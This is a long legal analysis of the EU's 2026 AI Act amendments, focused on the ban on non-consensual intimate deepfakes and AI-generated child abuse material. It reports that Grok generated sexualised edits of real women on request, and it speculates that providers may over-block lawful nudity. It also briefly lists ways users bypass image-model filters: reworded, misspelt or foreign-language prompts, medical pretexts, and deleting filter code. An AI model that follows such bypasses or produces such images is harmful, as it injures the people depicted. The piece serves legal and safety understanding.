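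In a statement for the minutes, published in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), Belgium explicitly called the ban a prerequisite for its support of the law. It also regretted that the law gave companies more time to start marking AI-generated content, because it considered such marking important for protecting people from deepfakes.

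## What relief did companies get in the same law?

The Digital Omnibus on AI mainly gave companies more time. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, by 16 months for uses such as hiring and by 12 months for AI in regulated products. It also cut paperwork for smaller firms, moved machinery to its own safety law and relaxed a duty to train staff. Companies also got extra time to mark AI-generated content, which Belgium regretted, but this extension was much shorter and ended on the day the ban began to apply.

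| Duty | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| At least one national test environment ("sandbox") in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

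### More time for high-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a product. The listed uses are in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a guide by the law firm Cuatrecasas. AI in a product can be high-risk if it serves as a safety component, such as in a medical device.

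The European Commission originally proposed applying the high-risk rules to companies only once standards and other support tools were ready, with a maximum delay of 16 months, as its *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) explained. Lawmakers replaced this with fixed dates, a change that A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists among the main compromises of May. Companies can now plan for a known date, but the rules will apply then even if the standards aren't ready. The recitals only urge the Commission to have the standards in place "in due time".

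For some systems the delay will last much longer than 16 months. Under the Act's grace period, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The European Union clarified in the recitals of the amending regulation that if one unit is sold before the deadline, later units of the same type and model also qualify for the grace period.

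A company that first sells a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can keep selling that version to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the system is intended for public authorities, the company has until 2 August 2030 to comply. The original Act already included this grace period, but the postponement moved the cut-off date, so it now also covers systems launched during the extra 16 months.

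Nudifiers get no such treatment. The grace period does not affect Article 5, so the ban applies to old and new systems alike.

### Machinery and other products

Lawmakers moved the EU's Machinery Regulation to a different part of the AI Act's list of product laws so that machine makers would not face two sets of rules, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to machinery.

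The Commission must now add corresponding AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Lawmakers asked for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so in principle manufacturers gain a single set of rules rather than an exemption. Whether the protection is the same will depend on what the Commission writes.

Medical devices, toys and lifts stay under the AI Act, but their manufacturers may still get some of the relief that machinery makers got. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where companies can skip particular AI Act requirements because the product's own safety law protects people at least as well.

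Lawmakers also narrowed the term "safety component", which often decides whether AI in a product is high-risk. They found the old definition too unclear and feared it would cover AI with no real bearing on safety. A component now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency, user assistance or non-safety quality control does not count. In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors from closing on someone would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not.

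The change is limited, because a part still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, even if the provider intended it only for convenience. Manufacturers can't avoid the rules by describing a dangerous part as a comfort feature.

### Staff training and smaller firms

Since February 2025, the Act had required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI systems sensibly. Companies must now take measures to support that knowledge, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular. The Commission had wanted to remove the obligation on companies altogether, according to Baker Botts' *The EU Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

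Much of the paperwork relief is for firms that are no longer small but not yet large. The original Act made some allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees. The Omnibus extends several of these allowances to "small mid-caps", which Baker Botts describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and less than €150 million in revenue. A growing company can therefore keep those allowances after it outgrows the smaller category.

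Small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies may use a simplified form for the technical documentation of a high-risk system. They may also scale their quality management (the internal procedures for keeping a system compliant) to their size. Any small or medium-sized firm without partner or linked companies can now use a still simpler version, previously open only to microenterprises. Mid-caps also get a lower ceiling on some fines, though not on those for prohibited practices such as supplying a nudifier.

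eeNews Europe's *EU digital package promises €155B in savings* gives the expected saving from the simpler documentation as €225 million a year. That would be about half of the €429.5 million that the Commission estimated for all its AI Act changes, if the two figures count savings in the same way. Both are forecasts about the proposal, and companies have not yet had to produce the documents in question.

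### Smaller changes

Several other amendments remove duplicate work. Deployers that must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights can refer to an assessment they have already done under data protection law. Products that meet the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Organisations that certify products can apply once for approval under both the AI Act and a product safety law. If a company concludes that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list of high-risk uses, it must still register the system, but with less information.

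The law also lets companies test more kinds of AI products in real-world conditions before selling them. The AI Office may set up an EU-level sandbox, where companies develop and test systems under supervision, with priority for smaller firms.

Checking whether an AI system discriminates can require sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity or health. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such data for this purpose. Deployers and providers of other systems can now do so too, if it is strictly necessary and other data would not work. This change could help the people affected by AI, but it reduces privacy.

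The law also adds obligations for some companies. If another company turns an AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now supply documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out such a change beforehand. Providers that fail to cooperate can be fined.

### The duty to mark AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. The mark can be information attached to a file or a pattern hidden in the content. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, and the marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Tools that only help with editing and do not substantially change the user's material are exempt, as are systems that the law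 authorises for detecting or preventing crime.

Providers that launched a system on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately. Lawmakers gave providers with systems already on the market until 2 December so that they could adapt without disrupting the market. The Commission had proposed a longer extension, to 2 February 2027. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a missing mark carries a lower maximum fine than a breach of the ban.

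Some companies announced their plans well before the December deadline; *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its Claude models. But EU-wide technical standards for marks, and detailed rules for detecting them, were still unfinished on 2 December, according to 凤凰网. Lawmakers had treated the lack of standards as a reason to delay the high-risk rules by more than a year, but they gave providers of image generators four months.

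The Omnibus did not postpone deployers' separate duty to label deepfakes visibly. Constantin (2026), in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*, wrote that both providers and deployers face new obligations from 2 August.

### Why a mark does not prevent the abuse

A nudifier could correctly mark every picture as AI-generated and still produce a sexual image of a woman who never agreed to it. The tool would comply fully with the marking rule, but the mark is no defence under the ban.

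Most people would not notice the mark, since it is meant for software to read. It helps only if a platform checks for it and acts on the result. A screenshot loses any information attached to the original file, although a pattern hidden in the pixels may survive. An anonymous operator who ignores the ban is also unlikely to follow the marking rule.

The recitals leave marking out of their list of safeguards, which suggests lawmakers did not see it as a way to prevent these images. The list only gives examples, though, so the omission alone is weak evidence.

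Marking may still help a platform find copies of a fake afterwards, or help the woman in it show an employer that the picture is not real.

### Was the delay justified?

Business groups argued that companies could not prepare for rules that lacked practical details. In October 2025, EAIF (2025), which represents European AI companies, thought the standards for high-risk systems were unlikely to be ready in time. A month later, Petri Salminen, president of the small-business association SMEunited, welcomed the proposed delay. He said smaller firms "must be able to rely on clear rules and adapted tools" before they start working on compliance, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025).

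They were right about the standards. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and the European Parliament's timeline of the Act records that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard, on quality management, on 30 July 2026. It took legal effect only on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. So on 2 August, the original deadline, no company could rely on a harmonised standard to show that its high-risk system complied. The other standards were still unfinished in October.

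Many governments also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act* warned that the Commission could start legal proceedings against those countries. The European Parliamentary Research Service found that by March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries. In June the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine countries that had named both required types of authority, 12 that had made partial progress and six, including Belgium, that had named none.

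This is good evidence that the preparations had gone badly, but it does not show that companies were unable to comply. Harmonised standards are optional. A company that follows them is presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but it can also meet them in its own way. That is harder and more expensive, especially for a small firm. Late standards also don't justify the permanent changes, such as the weaker training duty. The governments that approved the delay had also caused part of the problem.

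The argument against the delay is that people affected by high-risk systems have to wait longer for protection. Someone rejected by a hiring program in 2027 may have no right to the data checks and human oversight that the Act would have required from August 2026. I-Com (2026), an Italian think tank, reported in February that many respondents to the wider digital package feared it would affect fundamental rights too much, while others thought it simplified too little. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* also questioned the description of the package as merely technical. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that civil society groups were still urging EU leaders in November to back full enforcement of the Act.

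Lawmakers' own explanations support the concern about rights. In the recitals of the Omnibus, they wrote that biased scoring tools can effectively shut certain groups out of public services, and that the high-risk rules address bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with their assurance that the amendments would not reduce the level of protection, because the amendments do reduce it, at least during the delay.

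It is much less clear how much harm will result, partly because the Commission did no separate impact assessment. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, and enforcement in August 2026 would have been patchy anyway because so many authorities were missing. Some delay was therefore probably reasonable. The grace period is harder to defend, because a system launched during the delay can stay outside the high-risk rules long after the standards are ready.

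The new dates also rely on the same standards bodies finishing their work. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, companies will face the high-risk rules without them, unless lawmakers postpone the rules again.

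## Which images, recordings and people does the ban cover?

The ban covers realistic fake images, videos and audio of an identifiable person if the content is intimate or sexual and the person has not consented to it (Article 5(1), point (ba)). It also covers all AI-generated child sexual abuse material, even if the child does not exist, and consent is no defence (point (bb)). It does not cover nudes of invented adults, obvious cartoons or most pictures that put a real person in a bikini.

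Most of the definitions are in recital 12 of the European Union's amending regulation, not in Article 5 itself.

### What counts as realistic

A fake is realistic if it shows the person's face, voice or body in a way that would be credible in real life. The setting doesn't matter, so a believable nude of a woman standing on the moon would count. The fake also doesn't have to match the person's actual body or voice, since that requirement would give every nudifier an easy defence.

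The test is about how the person looks or sounds and doesn't require anyone to be deceived. For example, someone who orders a fake nude of a colleague knows that it is fake.

Lawmakers excluded cartoonish and physically impossible depictions of a person's body. The exclusion is easy to apply to a line drawing but harder to apply to a photographic face on a cartoon body, because the face meets the definition of realism while the body seems to fall under the exclusion. If authorities read the exclusion broadly, the provider of a nudification tool could add something absurd to every picture and claim to be outside the ban. Authorities will more likely ask whether the person as a whole looks credible. Under that test, a sixth finger, a common mistake in older AI images, should not be enough to make a fake nude lawful.

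### Images, videos, audio or similar material

Point (ba) covers sound as well as pictures, so it can apply to voice cloning. Audio can't show anyone's intimate parts, but it can present a person as taking part in sexual activity. The ban therefore covers a fake recording that uses a convincing copy of a colleague's voice to make it sound as if she is having sex. It is less clear whether the ban covers a cloned voice that only talks about sex in explicit terms, because talking may not be a "sexually explicit activity".

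Neither the article nor the recitals define "similar material". The phrase would naturally include a three-dimensional figure that the viewer can rotate, or an avatar in virtual reality. A chatbot that writes sexual stories about a real person probably does not break point (ba), because lawmakers tied realism to a face, a voice or a body, and text reproduces none of these.

### Who is identifiable

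The person does not have to be famous. Lawmakers wrote that they wanted to protect women, children and other individuals, and the typical target of a nudifier is someone the user knows. The regulation doesn't specify who must be able to identify the person. Requiring that strangers could identify them would make little sense, because a fake can harm someone even if only classmates or colleagues recognise them.

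People are usually identifiable by their face, but a voice or a distinctive tattoo could also be enough. A headless nude posted with a woman's name is a harder case, because readers will connect it with her but the picture itself arguably does not depict her.

Point (ba) does not cover wholly invented adults. During the negotiations, *Addition to the AI Act* (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026), a policy brief for the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, supported the ban but asked that it exempt nudity that involves no real person or that the person depicted has agreed to.

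Deployers break the ban only if they set out to make prohibited material, and the recitals expressly exclude accidents. For example, a photographer who asks a generator for an imaginary nude has not broken the ban if the picture happens to look like a neighbour.

### Intimate parts and the bikini problem

The list of intimate parts is in recital 12, not Article 5. It includes exposed buttocks and "exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae". Lawmakers introduced the list with the word "notably", so it may not be complete. A court could depart from it, but this seems unlikely for the parts it names, since nothing in Article 5 contradicts it.

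The word "female" presumably applies to nipples and areolae as well as breasts, because otherwise every fake picture of a shirtless man would count as intimate. Lawmakers gave no guidance on how to apply the word to transgender or non-binary people.

One of the most familiar requests from the Grok episode was to take a photo of a dressed woman and "put her in a bikini". Under the list, the ban doesn't cover the resulting image as long as no intimate part shows and she isn't engaged in sexual activity. This is true even if the picture is realistic, everyone recognises her, she objects and the user wanted to humiliate her. Lawmakers expressly left out realistic pictures of partly nude people whose intimate parts are not revealed, and this applies to underwear as well as swimwear.

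The cut of a bikini can affect whether the ban covers an image, because a thong that leaves the buttocks bare exposes a listed body part. See-through fabric is less certain, because the recital uses the words "exposed" and "revealed" without specifying whether they include a body part visible through clothing.

One reason to base the test on visible body parts is that clothing shops use AI to show customers how an item would look on them, and lawmakers named try-on applications among the uses they wanted to leave alone. Such a test is also much easier to build into a filter than one based on whether a picture is degrading. But point (ba) would not protect many of the women whose pictures Grok altered.

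A fake that shows sexually explicit activity instead of nudity can fall under the ban, even if the person in it is fully dressed. A realistic video of a clothed woman performing oral sex would count. Lawmakers did not define "sexually explicit activity" for point (ba), so an authority could reasonably decide either way on another kind of picture that users requested from Grok, showing women covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The woman may be dressed and doing nothing, but the picture implies that a sexual act has just taken place.

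### What valid consent requires

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. The first four requirements match the GDPR's definition of consent, and lawmakers added "explicit". This is close to what Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for.

These words rule out most excuses a maker might offer. Posting a public profile photo is not consent to anything sexual, and neither is staying silent. An actress who agrees because a studio threatens to drop her has not really agreed freely. Someone who doesn't know what the software will produce has not given informed consent.

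The person must also consent to "that generation or manipulation" specifically, so a model who posed for nude photographs has not consented to an AI video based on them.

Point (ba) covers consent to making the material, but not to publishing it. A performer might let a studio generate a nude scene with her likeness but forbid its release. If the studio releases it anyway, it may break its contract and several laws, but the release doesn't breach Article 5. The regulation doesn't cover what happens if she later withdraws her consent. The GDPR lets people do so, which would presumably stop the studio from making further scenes without making the earlier ones a breach of the ban.

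With valid consent, an AI system may generate realistic nudes of real people. Lawmakers were thinking particularly of medicine, and mentioned anatomical simulations and mammograms. They added that doctors may use such systems for diagnosis and treatment when a patient can't consent, for instance in an emergency. This exception appears only in the recital, while the article requires explicit consent and doesn't mention emergencies. An authority seems unlikely to pursue a hospital over this, but the doctor's protection depends on the recital, which is not binding by itself.

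Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann proposed requiring apps for editing images, videos and audio to obtain consent whenever they create content showing a real person, except for art and satire. That would have covered the bikini pictures. Lawmakers did not adopt this, so under the ban a person's consent matters only if the material is intimate or sexually explicit.

### Editing an existing intimate image

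Article 5(1b) exempts AI edits to genuine intimate photos from the ban if the edits neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of any sexual activity shown. Recital 12 gives the examples of changing the background, adding a text heading, and improving the contrast or brightness.

The exception does not depend on how the editor got the photo. A website that uses AI to brighten a stolen nude does not break point (ba) by doing so, although it may be breaking other laws by having or showing the photo.

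Editing an image that is already intimate is prohibited if the edit increases the exposure, such as turning a topless photo into a full nude, or changes the activity, such as turning a nude into a sex scene. Removing a black bar or blurring from a censored picture would probably count as increasing the exposure too, because it reveals or invents what was hidden.

Read literally, paragraph 1b might seem to exempt face swaps, one of the standard ways of making a deepfake. If a user takes an existing pornographic video and replaces the performer's face with a colleague's, the video still shows the same amount of nudity and the same sexual activity. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann name face-swapping apps as ordinary software that people can misuse for sexual deepfakes.

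That reading is probably wrong. Paragraph 1b removes certain edits from the meaning of "manipulation", but point (ba) also prohibits generating the material, and the app has generated a new sexual video of the colleague. Her exposure has gone from none to complete. The recital's examples all concern "mere enhancement" of an existing picture, which would be a strange way to describe a face swap. Still, lawmakers could have avoided the doubt by limiting the exception to edits that don't change the person's identity.

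### Child sexual abuse material

Point (bb) takes its definition from Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's law against the sexual abuse of children. Broadly, the directive covers material that visually depicts a child (anyone under 18) in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. It similarly treats people who appear to be children, and also covers live pornographic performances.

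An AI system that makes sexual images of children can break the ban even if the images show no identifiable person, such as when the children are invented. The same system would not break the ban by making sexual images of invented adults. Point (bb) contains no reference to consent, so neither a teenager nor a parent can make the material lawful by agreeing to it.

The editing exception does not apply here either because, as Jarovsky points out, paragraph 1b concerns only the ban on intimate material. Using AI to brighten an existing abuse image can therefore fall under point (bb), even though the same edit to an adult's private photo is outside point (ba).

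Both points can protect a real child, which may matter because the directive's definition covers only visual material and, for nudity, only sexual organs. It may therefore miss a sexual audio recording in a child's cloned voice, or a topless fake of a 15-year-old girl who isn't shown in any sexual conduct. Point (ba) can cover both cases if the child is identifiable. However, lawmakers did not specify in point (ba) the age from which a young person can give valid consent.

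Point (bb) has one exception, for cases where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from the directive, which makes certain conduct criminal only if a person has no right to do it. Radel-Cormann explains that the phrase lets member states provide a defence for material with a medical, scientific or similar purpose. Recital 13 also applies the defence to police work and safety testing.

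The defence depends on national law, so the same safety test could be lawful in one member state and risky in another. Companies that test across Europe will have to check each country's rules before trying to make a model produce this material.

Point (ba) has no matching exception for testers, but they need one much less. To check whether its generator undresses real people, a company can use photos of adults who have explicitly consented, an option that does not exist for child sexual abuse material.

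### How the rules apply to particular cases

The cases below concern material that a company or professional sets out to make with AI. The people depicted have not consented unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Case | Covered by the ban? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A realistic fake nude of a colleague | Yes | She is identifiable and her intimate parts are exposed |
| The same colleague in a bikini | No, if no intimate part shows | Partial nudity is not enough without sexual activity |
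| A cartoon caricature of a naked politician | No | The depiction of the body is not realistic |
| A photorealistic nude of a wholly invented adult | No | There is no identifiable person |
| A genuine private nude with the brightness increased | No | The edit does not add exposure or change any sexual activity |
| A colleague's cloned voice in a fake recording of sex | Yes | Audio counts, and the recording presents her as engaged in sexual activity |
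| An anatomical simulation for a patient who has explicitly agreed | No | The patient has consented |
| A photorealistic sexual image of an invented child | Yes, unless a "without right" defence applies | Point (bb) requires no identifiable person |

A "no" in the table means only that Article 5 does not prohibit the material. Someone who shares the private nude, for example, may still be prosecuted.

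### Does the ban restrict free expression too much?

Point (ba) has no exception for realistic nudes of real people that are works of art or political comment. An artist who used AI to make a photorealistic picture of a naked head of government, to mock the leader's vanity, would break the ban unless the leader agreed. A painter could make an equally realistic picture by hand without breaking the AI Act. The objection is that the law lets powerful people veto one form of satire only because of the tool the artist chose.

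Lawmakers responded to such concerns in recital 14. They accepted that the ban interferes with freedom of expression and information and with the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. They considered this justified because the ban is narrow and protects other people's rights, such as dignity, privacy and the rights of the child. For intimate material, it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people, where AI is used without consent to increase nudity or explicitness. Suppliers of general tools need only reasonable and adequate safeguards. Lawmakers also noted that the ban is in line with existing EU directives on child sexual abuse and violence against women.

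This is a good answer for most material. A satirist can still draw a leader naked, give him an impossible body or put him in ridiculous underwear. The ban rules out believable fake nudes, which do the most damage to ordinary people. Sexual deepfakes can also restrict free expression. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann describe their "silencing effect" on women, which limits women's part in democratic life.

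The answer is weaker for realistic satirical nudes. Lawmakers didn't mention satire in the recital or explain why an artist's purpose shouldn't matter. A court might still give weight to that purpose under the Charter. Until a court rules on this, professional artists have to assume they need consent.

The ban could have a larger effect on expression if companies are cautious. A generator may be unable to distinguish nudes of real people from nudes of invented ones, so a provider worried about a heavy fine could block all nudity, including the artistic nudes and imaginary people that lawmakers deliberately left out of the ban. Lawmakers wrote that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, but nothing obliges companies to let users generate nudity. It is not yet known how many will block it entirely.

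### People who have died

The regulation does not mention the dead. A realistic nude of a dead actress shows an identifiable person who can't consent. If "natural person" includes the dead, nobody could ever lawfully make such an image, and a film studio would break the ban by using AI for a realistic nude scene with Marie Antoinette.

A narrower reading, limited to living people, seems more likely. Lawmakers took most of their definition of consent from the GDPR, which does not protect the data of people who have died. The harms they listed, such as lasting psychological damage and the loss of personal autonomy, are also mostly harms to the living. But they also named human dignity, and many people would feel that a fake nude of a woman who died last month violates hers. Her family could also suffer badly from it.

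The uncertainty over whether the ban covers dead people matters little for ordinary nudifiers. A tool that undresses a photo of a dead woman will do the same to a photo of a living one, so it is illegal anyway. The uncertainty matters more to film-makers, artists and museums, who may want to depict one particular person from the past.

On 2 December the European Commission published draft guidelines on how the two prohibitions apply, and it is taking comments until 8 January 2027. In the final version, the Commission can explain how it interprets terms such as "identifiable" and "similar material", but the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what they mean.

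## When does a company that supplies an AI system break the ban?

A company breaks the ban if it supplies an AI system in the EU whose purpose is to make the prohibited material. It can also break the ban with a system built for something else, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such material with it and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Both rules are in Article 5(1a)(a) of the AI Act and apply equally to intimate images of adults and child sexual abuse material.

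The two rules for providers apply to supplying an AI system and do not cover research. A company that trains a model able to generate nudes does not break either rule if it keeps the model in the laboratory.

### Systems built to make the material

Safeguards are no defence if the intended purpose of a system is to make the material. The AI Act defines the intended purpose by what the provider says about the system in its instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documentation. If an operator advertises that its website can undress any woman in a photo, that is strong evidence of a breach. Telling customers in the terms of use to upload only pictures of themselves is unlikely to help.

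The operator could delete the adverts and call the product a photo editor. That would make the purpose harder to prove, but an authority could then rely on the rule on missing safeguards, which applies whatever the provider intended.

### Systems that people can misuse

The provider of a system with another purpose breaks the Article 5 ban only if all four conditions are met.

| Condition | What it adds | What it leaves out |
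| --- | --- | --- |
| The material is a reasonably foreseeable outcome | The provider should have expected it from the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions | Results that nobody could have expected |
| The outcome is reproducible | Users can get it again | A one-off accident |
| It requires no significant technical modification | The system can do it more or less as supplied | A system that someone first has to rebuild or retrain |
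| Reasonable and adequate safeguards are missing | The provider has failed to prevent the material reliably or to correct misuse | A well-protected system that occasionally fails |

Because of these conditions, *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), a guide from INHOPE, the international association of hotlines for reporting abuse material, stresses that the law is not a blanket ban on image generators.

Since the Grok episode, few companies that let users edit photos of people could plausibly claim that sexual misuse was unforeseeable. The maker of a tool that draws floor plans could make that claim more easily.

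Lawmakers set no numerical threshold for "reproducible". If a prompt produces a fake nude in one attempt out of 20 and the system refuses the other 19, an authority would probably still call the result reproducible, because the user only has to keep trying.

The condition about technical modification is the hardest to apply. Rewording a prompt does not modify the system, so providers have to expect users to try misspellings, other languages or a claim that the picture is for a doctor. Retraining a model on thousands of pornographic images probably is a significant modification. Users of some image models download small add-on files that teach the model a new subject or style, and these fall between the two cases. Adding one takes little effort but can completely change what the model draws, and lawmakers did not specify whether "significant" refers to the effort or the effect.

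In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked lawmakers not to ban systems that people can bypass only "with considerable effort". The final wording gives providers less protection. A prompt that gets around a filter may take weeks to find, but it involves no technical modification, and anyone can copy it once it circulates on a forum.

### What makes safeguards adequate

Article 5 does not define "reasonable and adequate", so providers have to rely on recital 12 of the EU's amending regulation. Preventive measures should be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they align with the state of the art, roughly the best methods now available, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. Providers have to account for misuse they know about or could reasonably foresee, including foreseeable ways around the safeguards.

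The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and finished images, restricting certain uses, and detecting abuse. None of these is compulsory, and a provider may need several.

A provider has to satisfy both halves of the definition of "adequate". If it copies the best filter on the market but the filter still lets many fake nudes through on its own system, it has to do something else, such as refusing to edit photos of real people. An authority would have little reason to object to a home-made method that works well, even if it differs from what the rest of the industry does and so might seem to fail the first half. The comparison with industry practice is meant to stop companies from using outdated protection.

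"Demonstrably" suggests that a provider should have evidence that its safeguards work, and proof that it bought a filter would not show this. The obvious evidence is a test in which staff try to make the material in many different ways and record how often they succeed.

The article, which is binding, requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recital accepts measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The recital is probably meant to explain that "reliably" does not mean perfectly. But a recital can't override an article, so a provider whose safeguards only modestly reduce that likelihood risks breaking the ban.

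Providers must correct misuse as well as take measures to prevent it. A company with an excellent filter can therefore still break the ban if it ignores repeated complaints about a prompt that defeats the filter. The correction has to be reasonable for the system and the way the company distributes it. A company that runs its generator on its own website can block a prompt or suspend an account. Lawmakers suggested that such companies could also track and report cases of misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

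### Nudifier sites and adult-content generators

A dedicated nudifier site is the easiest case to judge. Supplying one in the EU breaks the ban regardless of its filters, because its purpose is to make intimate images of people without their consent.

An adult-content generator that depicts only invented adults can be lawful, because its normal output is outside the ban. But the provider still needs safeguards against foreseeable misuse, such as customers uploading a photo of a colleague, typing in the name of an actress or asking for someone who looks 14.

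Some generators are meant to make sexual images of real people who have agreed, for example performers who sell pictures of themselves. Under Recital 12, the provider of such a system should distribute it in a way that allows "the reliable collection and demonstration of consent", in compliance with the GDPR. The recital's sentence on this is badly drafted, because it refers to systems intended to make material "falling under this prohibition", and records of consent could not make those systems lawful. The sentence makes sense only if lawmakers meant systems for intimate images of real people in general, which become lawful when the person consents.

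A checkbox saying "I have permission" would almost certainly fail, because it records the customer's claim rather than the consent of the woman in the photo and provides no later proof that she agreed. A better system might verify the woman's identity, compare her face with the uploaded picture, and ask her to approve the specific kind of image. The provider would also need to be sure she is an adult, because consent is no defence for child sexual abuse material.

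Such checks put the people they protect at risk, because the provider would hold identity documents or face scans alongside sexual images, and a leak would be very harmful. Lawmakers presumably mentioned the GDPR in the same sentence for this reason, but they did not explain how much proof of consent a provider should keep or for how long.

### General chatbots that edit images

Whether a general chatbot breaks the ban depends on whether its safeguards are good enough, because nobody sells one for undressing people. An image model that can draw nudity will usually meet the first three conditions if users can upload a photo and ask for changes. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google already block prompts asking for a person to appear naked or in a sexual act, but that users can get around these blocks. A bypass does not automatically make the chatbot illegal under Article 5. That depends on how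 easily and how often the bypass works, whether the company could have foreseen it, and what the company does once it finds out.

Grok would very likely have failed this test in early January 2026 if the ban had applied then. Users made the pictures with plain requests, in public and in huge numbers, so the misuse and its scale were easy to see. The bikini pictures would not have met the ban's definition, but users also asked for material that came closer to it.

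Many chatbots and photo apps send the user's request to a model that belongs to another company. The company that offers the chatbot or app under its own name is still the provider of that system, and it has to make sure that the safeguards work in its own product. It may rely on filters that the model's owner runs, but it is also responsible if those filters are weak.

Köver reads the ban as applying only to the part of a general system that generates the prohibited material, but Article 5 refers to the AI system and doesn't divide it into parts. The two readings may differ little in practice, because a provider could comply by switching off image editing and leaving the rest of the chatbot unchanged.

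### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the model's trained parameters, a very large set of numbers. They do nothing on their own, so a user needs other software to load them, enter a prompt and display the picture.

Article 5 prohibits supplying certain AI systems, not AI models. Lawmakers explained in the recitals of the original AI Act that a model is an essential component of a system, but becomes a system only when a developer adds further components, such as a user interface. A company that publishes only the weights of an image model therefore probably does not break the ban, even if the model can draw realistic nudes of real people.

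That result is uncomfortable because free programs for running image models are easy to find, so a user may be able to turn a file of weights into a working nudifier in a few minutes. Someone could even train a model specifically for undressing women and publish only the weights. An authority would then have good reason to look for anything that turns the release into a system, such as an online demo, a ready-made program in the same download or instructions for using the three together. Many releases include at least one of these. But if the publisher has released only weights, it is hard to see how the wording of Article 5 covers the release.

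Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted protection in the underlying models as well as in the prompts that users enter. Lawmakers included cleaning training data and refusal training among their examples, and both change the model itself. But they imposed the duty on whoever supplies the system, so a developer who needs such protection may have to choose a safer model or retrain an unsafe one.

The separate EU rules for general-purpose AI models may apply to the publisher of the weights. Those rules do not contain the nudifier ban.

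### The limits of the open-source exemption

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence from most of its rules, unless they are high-risk, fall under Article 5 or need labelling under Article 50. A nudifier prohibited under Article 5 is therefore still unlawful even if its provider publishes the code and charges nothing.

A narrower exception may apply to hobbyists. Someone places a system on the market only if they supply it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. A student who shares a nudifier program on a coding site and earns nothing from it may not be acting commercially, but a company that gives the program away to attract paying customers is.

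How a system is released still affects how its provider has to respond to reports of misuse. The publisher of a downloadable program can't block a user or repair copies that people already have, but it can release a corrected version and stop offering the old one.

Prevention is harder. Suppose a company publishes a complete image generator with a filter that checks each picture before showing it. If users can remove the filter by deleting one line of code, doing so is arguably not a significant technical modification, and it is certainly foreseeable. The company would then need protection that is harder to remove, such as safeguards trained into the model. If authorities instead decide that any change to the code is significant, an easily removable filter could be enough. Which changes count as significant is probably the most important open question for developers of open-source image tools.

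Köver reports that groups such as AlgorithmWatch warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. They feared this would paralyse free research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. The final text avoids the extreme version of that problem, since a provider is not responsible for what others do with a system after they significantly modify it.

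### Apps built on an open model

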